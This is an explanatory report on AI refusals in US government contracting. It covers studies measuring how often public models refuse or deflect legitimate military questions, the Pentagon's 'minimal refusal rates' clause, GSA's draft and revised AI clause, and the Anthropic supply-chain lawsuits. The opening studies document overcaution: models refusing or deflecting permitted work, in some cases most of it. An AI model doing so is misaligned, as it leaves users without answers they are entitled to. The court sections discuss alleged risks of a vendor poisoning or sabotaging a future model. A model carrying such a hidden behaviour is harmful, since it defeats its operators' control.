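*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model classified the response as a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or a statement that the tested model lacked the information.

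The table shows results for some models from the four companies that won Pentagon agreements in 2025 and for the public model that answered most often.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
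| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

The blank responses probably came from filters, which FitzGerald and colleagues expect would be much easier for a vendor to change than the model's trained behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with its reasoning mode off but only 16.6% with it on.

The veterans picked questions likely to cause trouble, so soldiers would not see these refusal rates in everyday work. If one request in a hundred were of this kind, GPT 5.2 would refuse about 1% of all requests. The method may also miss some deflections, since a vague answer without one of the listed phrases never reaches the judge. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. However, they reported that one of their own military models answered only 3% of the questions.

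*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals. The researchers gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. One question asks what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violent wording that might set off a filter. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused.

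The two studies' results differ even for DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered most often in the veterans' test. In the multiple-choice test, it refused questions in nine of the twelve categories. This may be partly because Johns and colleagues counted any response that did not correspond to A, B or C as a refusal, so a badly formatted answer would count as one. The larger difference is in the questions, since a model can explain the rule on civilian casualties and still refuse to help plan an attack that complies with it.

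Some refusals seemed to depend on vocabulary. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they involved borders and sovereignty.

Neither study tested the versions that vendors supply under their Pentagon agreements, and developers have since released newer models. Both studies used only questions that a model ought to answer, so a model that would help with anything, including a crime, would get a perfect score. The results can therefore show how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work, but not how much misuse they prevent.

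### Document P00003

The Intercept's lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts produced a document that seemed to settle whether OpenAI had to supply a compliant model. The document, labelled P00003, updates the prototype agreement that OpenAI reached with the department in 2025. Its list of work for OpenAI includes testing and improving what it calls "Mission Models" for national security tasks. The document defines Mission Models as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

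Such an additional term could turn a permission into a duty. But "minimal" has no number attached, and nothing the government released explains which requests the models should stop refusing. It might mean almost no refusals of any kind, or as few as possible while keeping certain safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, took it to mean "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is also reasonable, because vendors were already selling models that refused less. In 2025 Anthropic advertised that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and it kept its two red lines.

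There was good reason at first to think the text was final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for executed contracts only, not drafts. None of the released documents were marked as drafts, and two of them contained the language on refusals. A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicated that the company had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the refusal clause was the signed and executed version.

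Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full account of how the department came to release it, but later stopped replying. Days after the first confirmation, the government's lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

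OpenAI's denial was more specific. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the language, the department agreed to remove it, and the company "has never agreed" to a contract requiring minimal refusal rates. A department spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. Only Evans's denial rules out an earlier contract that has since lapsed, and neither rules out different wording with a similar effect.

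The signature of 6 February does not prove OpenAI wrong, because the company could have signed for a later text with the same number. The lawyer's first confirmation is also weak evidence if it relied on the same mistaken file. A mix-up between versions is plausible, and the department could confirm it by releasing the signed text.

Even by OpenAI's account, the department had asked for a model with minimal refusals. The record therefore supports the claim that officials wanted more than permission to use the models, but it does not establish that OpenAI agreed to provide such a model or ever built one. In the agreement of 27 February, the redacted section on testing and refining models still has "Mission Models" in its heading, so the agreement kept that part of the project, whether or not it kept the definition. The redacted text might contain a softer target for refusals, a list of requests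 that the model must still decline, or nothing about refusals.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

On 9 February, three days after the signature, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Two days later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but would supply the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. Google and xAI had agreed to the same clause earlier and had also removed some restrictions from their models. The report relies partly on unnamed sources and does not identify those restrictions.

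OpenAI called its product "a custom version", with safeguards in the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". This need not contradict Albergotti, since OpenAI could have customised the hosting and data protection without retraining the model. A defence official said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that engineers had built the finished product, ChatGPT Mil, to be separate from the commercial model. Its refusals may therefore differ from those of the version described in February.

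The Pentagon could also accept standard guardrails on GenAI.mil while requesting minimal refusals elsewhere. P00003 concerned models for national security problems, whereas the portal handles unclassified work such as logistics and administration. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. A model that summarises procurement rules will seldom need to discuss lethal force, so ordinary guardrails hinder the department less there than on a classified network.

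OpenAI defended its February agreement by contrasting itself with other labs, which it said had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It promised not to provide models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. A model retrained to recognise legitimate military requests could meet that promise and still refuse much less than the consumer version. The promise would conflict with a request for "minimal refusal rates" only if the department also wanted the remaining safeguards removed.

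### The cost of refusing and the value of a check

A needless refusal can do harm in a military setting. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a legitimate question from someone who may be in danger and short of time. Johns and colleagues note that refusals were rare in their test but tended to concentrate in consequential areas, such as when soldiers may attack and how they must treat detainees. A soldier who gets no answer about detainees may have to guess. Refusals are also harder for commanders to plan around than a written ban on a particular use, because a refusal can depend on a word in the request or on whether reasoning is switched on.

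Emil Michael made a broader complaint to CNBC, saying that Claude models would "pollute" the military supply chain because Anthropic had built in a "different policy preference", and that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude. Test results for Claude Gov on military tasks would be better evidence, because a document about a model's intended values doesn't show how often the model fails at those tasks.

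Refusals also protect the department from its own users. Some of the many people with access to GenAI.mil may try to look up a former partner or use a stolen account for something worse. Military leaders would presumably want the model to decline those requests. Zero refusals is therefore the wrong target even for a customer that rejects all vendor limits.

Refusals do much less to guard against error. They depend on what the request looks like, so they offer no protection when a model misidentifies a vehicle or misstates a rule. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 each averaged 95.4% on the multiple-choice test while refusing almost nothing, so nearly all their failures were wrong answers. Users may not notice a confident mistake, but after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere. Amodei's argument that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons therefore supports testing and human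 review, which trained refusals cannot replace.

Refusals might still stop an unlawful operation before a court or inspector learns of it. But an analyst who wants to identify protesters could describe the job as a search for foreign agents, and a model given only that description would have little reason to refuse. If it did refuse, the analyst could try another vendor's model. Lopez's Pentagon News article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the three chatbots available to users of GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion".

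Khlaaf worries about models with few safeguards, but she also objects to private corporations making decisions in war "that are ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails constrain a state's military. Lawfare observes that employees of AI companies write most of the documents that set their models' values, with some outside consultation. Soldiers and voters have no vote on those documents. Albergotti thinks the decisions will probably fall to the people in the military who answer for the outcome.

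This objection is stronger against refusals than against a written red line. The department could read Anthropic's two limits before it signed, but it discovers many refusals only when the model refuses. Yet a vendor's judgement would remain in the model even if the vendor lost the power to refuse. The same employees would still decide which sources the model relies on, how it expresses doubt and whether it warns a user about a risky plan. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a legitimate request before a developer can train a model to accept it.

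The department could make that decision itself by giving vendors a list of lawful military tasks a model must perform and requests it must decline, then testing every new version against both. The 2025 agreements already allow it to share benchmark datasets for military uses with the four companies, according to The Intercept. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting the risks of their own products, so independent testers would be preferable to the vendors. In unclear cases, the model could ask the user to confirm the authority for a request and record the answer. This would delay an urgent task less than a refusal would, and it would leave evidence for an inspector.

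Until the department adopts something of the kind, a vendor's refusals last only as long as the department tolerates them. Altman told employees on 3 March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). If the department finds the safety stack too restrictive, it can turn to the other suppliers on its classified networks, including Google.

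## The lawful-purpose clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, proposed its own AI terms. The draft would have let agencies use AI products "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the products from refusing requests because of a vendor's policies. Unlike the Pentagon's standard clause, the draft was public and open to comment. By June, GSA had withdrawn both demands.

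GSA planned to put the clause into its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts for commercial products and services. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, an analysis by the law firm Burr & Forman, places the draft in the context of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The breakup may have influenced the final wording, but the draft is nine pages long and dated February, so GSA had probably started work on it before the talks failed.

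### The March draft

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for the length of the contract, so a vendor could not withdraw permission partway through over a use it disliked. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could also have used it to search applicants' social media posts, provided that was lawful. The clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms, including a vendor's usage policy against such searches.

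GSA added that "The AI System must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies". The drafters evidently thought the words "any lawful Government purpose" would not be enough to make a model comply. But they wrote that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training.

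The rule would therefore have applied mainly to the filters and guardrails that operate while a model is running, as Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* explains. A company that relies on classifiers, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, would have had to switch many of them off, while a company whose model refuses only because of its training could have left the model unchanged. This would have given vendors a reason to move safeguards from filters into training, where mistaken refusals take longer to correct.

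GSA did not define "discretionary". Few laws specify what a chatbot must refuse, so the word probably covered most safety filters, including those that block help with biological weapons. Yet the same draft required contractors to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a product's "safety guardrails", so GSA apparently wanted the products agencies used to have some guardrails.

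The draft also made the contractor "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause". A service provider was any company that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if it had no subcontract. A consulting firm that sold an agency a tool built on Claude would have been in breach if Anthropic's filter blocked a lawful request, even though the firm could not turn the filter off.

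The draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change the licence for an individual order, including the rule on refusals. A vendor with enough bargaining power might have kept its limits that way. The agency and the contractor could not renegotiate the contractor's responsibility for its suppliers.

### The June rewrite

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that companies objected to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence and GSA's informal way of making the rule. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in its comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the draft would undermine its own objectives and President Trump's wider AI policy. GSA extended the comment period by two weeks, postponed the clause and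 published a new draft on 17 June.

The new licence was still irrevocable, but GSA had "strictly limited" it to the "specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The agency with the benefits chatbot would now have to amend its order before searching anyone's social media posts. But a broadly worded order, such as one for "data analysis in support of the agency's mission", would permit much of what the March draft did. Venable therefore advises AI providers that care how agencies use their systems to watch the scope of each order.

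GSA dropped the rule on refusals. It also restricted the licence to an AI product's "commercially available features", so vendors can also argue that if the commercial product comes with filters, an agency has no right to a version without them.

GSA replaced the single category of service provider with four supplier roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes these as the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it to a particular use and the one that delivers the finished product. The main contractor had to pass on a separate set of terms for each role. It now had to exercise "due diligence" in choosing and overseeing these companies, and it could rely on the terms it had passed on or on a supplier's attestation. Pullin and colleagues thought this still left contractors with a heavy burden, since some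 suppliers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting federal work.

### Who answers for someone else's model

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline. The trade association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but said the draft set unworkable terms for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

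Much of the argument had shifted to how much responsibility contractors should bear. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) quotes Palantir calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI system. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to impose one government-wide. Nvidia, which publishes open models, objected to the duties on developers because the publisher of a downloadable model might never receive government data.

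These objections reflect each company's place in the supply chain, and each would shift the burden to someone else. They are still compatible, because a hosting company can protect the data on its servers and a developer can explain how it trained the model, but neither can do the other's job. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, wrote that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". That is a sound rule for assigning blame, but it leaves the agency without a remedy if the only company able to fix a problem has made no commitment to the government.

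GSA adopted much of Nvidia's position in the version it issued at the end of September. The main contractor now has to pass terms only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it must use "best efforts" in vetting them. It must also report any material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. "Best efforts" may require more work than due diligence, but a contractor that vets a supplier thoroughly does not have to guarantee the supplier's conduct, which the March draft would have required.

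The table follows the three provisions through the drafts.

| Provision | March | June | October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | "for any lawful Government purpose" | "strictly limited" to the work in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording | Narrowed |
| Refusals under vendor policy | "must not refuse" | Removed | No reported return | Dropped |
| Responsibility for suppliers | "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence" | "due diligence" over four kinds of supplier | "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors that handle government data | Narrowed |

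Will's account of the October changes does not quote the licence, so GSA may have changed the wording again. But returning to "any lawful Government purpose" would have been a large reversal, and the critics who responded that month welcomed the new text.

GSA has explained its revisions only in general terms. At a public session in July, officials said they wanted a clause that protected the public's data and let agencies adopt AI quickly, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In October a spokesperson told Will that the agency was reducing duplicate burdens and improving "commercial workability". Concern for workability would explain why GSA dropped the rule on refusals, since vendors sell filtered products to everyone else, but the spokesperson did not mention the rule. GSA also did not concede that a vendor is entitled to restrict lawful government work.

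The clause is also provisional. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can apply without completing a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, which will involve another round of public comment.

### Political neutrality and refusals

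Even after GSA dropped the rule on refusals, an agency could have challenged a refusal under another part of the June draft. The March version required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful and politically neutral answers. The June draft removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure that the model complied. An official could have treated a refusal to discuss immigration enforcement, for example, as evidence of ideological bias. Pullin and colleagues saw significant consequences for products with built-in safety policies and advised contractors to record each time a model declined a query relevant to government work.

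Civil-society groups focused on the draft's neutrality requirements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn named them as a key concern in a joint letter to GSA. By then the agency had removed the lawful-purpose licence.

In October GSA cut most of the neutrality language and asked contractors only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Tillipman, who called the earlier requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the shorter text left less opportunity for political misuse, but thought an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

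His worry is reasonable because GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she could not interpret that phrase exactly. The government may also suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed this only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. An agency that considers a model too restrictive can therefore stop using it without proving a breach. This gives vendors a commercial reason to reduce refusals but does not require them to.

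GSA also kept the requirement that contractors report changes that weaken safety guardrails, even though it gave up its claim to unrestricted use. Tillipman fears the Pentagon will find this kind of oversight harder to demand.

### What carries over to military contracts

The clause does not govern the Pentagon's own purchases. It appears in a memorandum of instructions to GSA's acquisition workforce, while the Pentagon writes its own contract terms and can use other transaction agreements. However, military offices can also order commercial products through GSA. The March draft defined "Government" as "any entity authorized to obtain procurement services through GSA", so a military office that bought a chatbot this way might have received the unlimited licence. The Pentagon's agreements for its classified networks are separate.

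Palantir's objection applies almost unchanged to military work. If the Pentagon had required Palantir to guarantee that Claude would carry out every lawful request on Maven, Palantir would have been promising something only Anthropic could deliver. The Pentagon could copy GSA and ask for best efforts, but commanders could not tell from a contractor's diligence whether the model will work, so testing it beforehand would be more useful.

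The argument from emergencies is weaker for civilian agencies. If a chatbot in a benefits office refuses to answer a question, a staff member can usually answer it later. GSA therefore gave up less by dropping its rule on refusals than the Pentagon would have. Its decision shows that a government buyer can manage without such a rule for ordinary office work, but it is weak evidence about whether the military could do so in combat.

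Civilian agencies have little use for autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's other red line, surveillance, matters at least as much to them as to the military. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has bought phone location data, and the Posse Comitatus Act does not restrict civilian law enforcement. Under the March draft, Anthropic would have had to give such agencies the permission it had just refused Hegseth, or negotiate an exception in each order.

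GSA instead expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, eight months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon had finished phasing out Claude only weeks before. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies can now get 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase.

Vendors also had a stronger position with GSA than with the Pentagon. They had nearly seven weeks to respond to the June draft, while Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. They could object through trade associations, so no company had to oppose the government alone. Some companies warned GSA that they might sell to the government through other channels, which would have made GSA's contracts less useful to agencies. The Pentagon has less to fear from such a threat now that eight companies have agreed to its terms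 for classified work.

A public comment process would still help the Pentagon find drafting problems before it signs, such as an undefined "discretionary policy" or a duty the contractor cannot perform. It would be less certain to protect the people an agency might watch. Most of the companies' comments concerned their own costs and liabilities, and GSA's narrower licence does not prohibit any kind of surveillance. Each agency instead settles the permitted uses with its contractor, order by order, which is close to the "regulation by contract" that Tillipman criticises at the Pentagon.

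## Court rulings on a vendor's right to refuse

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, and the courts reached opposite results on what the government may do to a vendor that refuses its terms. Neither decided whether the government could force such a vendor to supply its model, which Hegseth had also threatened to do.

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. Anthropic challenged that designation in a district court in San Francisco. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has 60 days to petition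 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The freedom to stop buying

In the San Francisco case, nobody disputed that the department may choose its own AI vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but wrote that the injunction did not require the department to use the company's products. She repeated this on 27 August, when she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A vendor that refuses the department's terms can therefore expect to lose its contract, and Lin's judgment gives it no way to prevent that.

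The government's reasons for ending a contract can still matter, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment gives some protection to contractors as well as public employees. Officials therefore cannot always end a contract over something the contractor said. The department could drop a vendor because its terms prohibit bulk surveillance, but it would have a weaker legal case if it did so because the vendor's chief executive had criticised surveillance in a newspaper. A vendor that refuses a term usually explains why, so it may be hard to prove which reason officials acted on. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin thought earlier cases had settled that it could not.

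Stopping work under an existing contract carries other risks. Trope says that officials record contractors' performance and consult the records when awarding later contracts. A vendor that halts work during a dispute could get a poor report, but refusing new terms before signing is not a failure to perform. Even a serious failure need not end the relationship. In 1991 the department terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's stealth aircraft contract for default, but Trope notes that it usually still considers bids from such companies.

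### Judge Lin's ruling on penalties

The measures against Anthropic went well beyond ending a contract. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

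Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic was the easiest measure for Lin to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. In court, the government's lawyers described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even to write software for a national security system unless the department separately told them not to. This position is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its model, since a sabotaged model could also write sabotaged code.

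Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously tamper with it or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael had written that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms would give the company "an operational veto". Lin disagreed because she read the statute as aimed at hacking and other covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes a passage from March in which she rejected the government's reading as an "Orwellian notion".

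The government later shifted from Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation to arguing that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that many defence software vendors could try the same thing. The department tests each version of Claude before using it and had no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with one. Lin also found that officials had skipped safeguards in the statute and the department's regulations. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, although the record contains no discussion of any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic.

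Lin based her finding of retaliation on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's denunciation of the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's written statement that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

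Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February partly supports that reply, because he made the penalty depend on whether Anthropic accepted his contract terms. But the department had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Officials were probably angry about both the refusal and the publicity, and the legal test required the government to separate the two motives.

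A vendor that refuses quietly would find it harder to prove retaliation, because most of Lin's evidence of motive concerns Anthropic's public statements, although she also counted its private explanations to the department as protected speech. Such a vendor would depend more on her interpretation of section 3252, under which insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. It could also rely on her due process ruling that the government should have told Anthropic the basis for the designation in advance and let it respond. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistaken belief that it could control Claude after delivery.

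Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, thinks Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system but "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good argument for buying from another vendor, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not explain why the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management also had to stop using Claude.

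### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on exclusion

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

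At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her case largely on trust. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the department had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a department that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that distrust of the vendor, combined with AI's unpredictability, might be enough to justify the exclusion. Since every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, only distrust distinguished Anthropic from the vendors the department kept.

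In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to the opinion, the department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a security risk covered by the 2018 act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this holding. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

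The majority came close to treating usage restrictions themselves as a security risk. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to a Reuters report in Defense News. But a contract clause cannot shut down a model, and Anthropic could not shut Claude down once it was running on the department's systems. His concern makes more sense if it is about future versions, with the restriction as evidence of what the vendor may do later. A vendor that insists on a restriction might train the next model to enforce it, and the department's tests might miss the change.

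For a vendor, that distinction may not make much practical difference. Suppose a company sells the department translation software and prohibits its use in interrogations. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, officials could buy other software but could not label the company a security risk merely because of the prohibition. Under the majority's approach to the 2018 act, they could argue that the company might build the prohibition into its next release and that the software would then fail when an interrogator needed it. They would need some support for that prediction, but Anthropic's case suggests that a refusal and a loss of trust could provide much of it.

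Others also expect the ruling to affect companies besides Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply-chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

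### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do, and Lin could not see how an American company became an adversary by arguing over a contract. The 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so the government has less need to show that the supplier is hostile, but it must still identify a risk of manipulation.

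The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Both were much harder to justify on security grounds than removing Claude from military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain.

The table compares the two rulings. It gives the majority's views on notice and motive as Anthropic described them in a later petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

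| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Motive | Direct evidence that speech was a motive | No evidence of retaliatory intent |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion upheld |

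The statutes cannot explain why the courts differed on motive and notice. Hegseth made both designations during the same dispute, so the courts drew different conclusions about his motive from much of the same evidence. On notice, Lin relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August in a case brought by Hesai, which held that the firm was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company.

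Both rulings can nevertheless apply at the same time. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it may not forbid those contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. Civilian agencies may also buy Claude.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges ("en banc"). It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the required notice by citing urgency in "a single conclusory sentence". Anthropic said this gave it less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which the same court has said must usually receive notice first.

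A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the petition. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. In an article for DefenseScoop, Vincent (2026) reports their main arguments:

- The D.C. Circuit alone hears challenges under the 2018 act, so its ruling applies to defence contractors nationwide.
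- The security rationale was a pretext, because officials announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification.
- The department punished Anthropic for its public comments and its refusal, as a warning to other companies.
- A lawful process would have considered the risks of the two capabilities Anthropic refused to provide.

The argument about pretext is better supported than the argument from the dangers of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lin found that Michael finished his risk memorandum one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation. The dangers are good reasons for Congress to restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they do not establish whether a particular vendor's product is secure.

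The Pentagon did not immediately comment on the brief to DefenseScoop, and it told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. It has not responded in court either, but the winning side may answer a rehearing petition only if the judges ask it to. The government's position remains what Swingle argued in May, that the department no longer trusted Anthropic and could not wait for a slower or less intrusive remedy.

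The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no decision was known by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the full court is willing to overrule such panels. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but Claude's exclusion from military systems would remain in force unless the court suspended or overturned it.

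In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Popular AI (2026) noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the government could also appeal Lin's final judgment, issued in August.

### Compelled supply and the Defense Production Act

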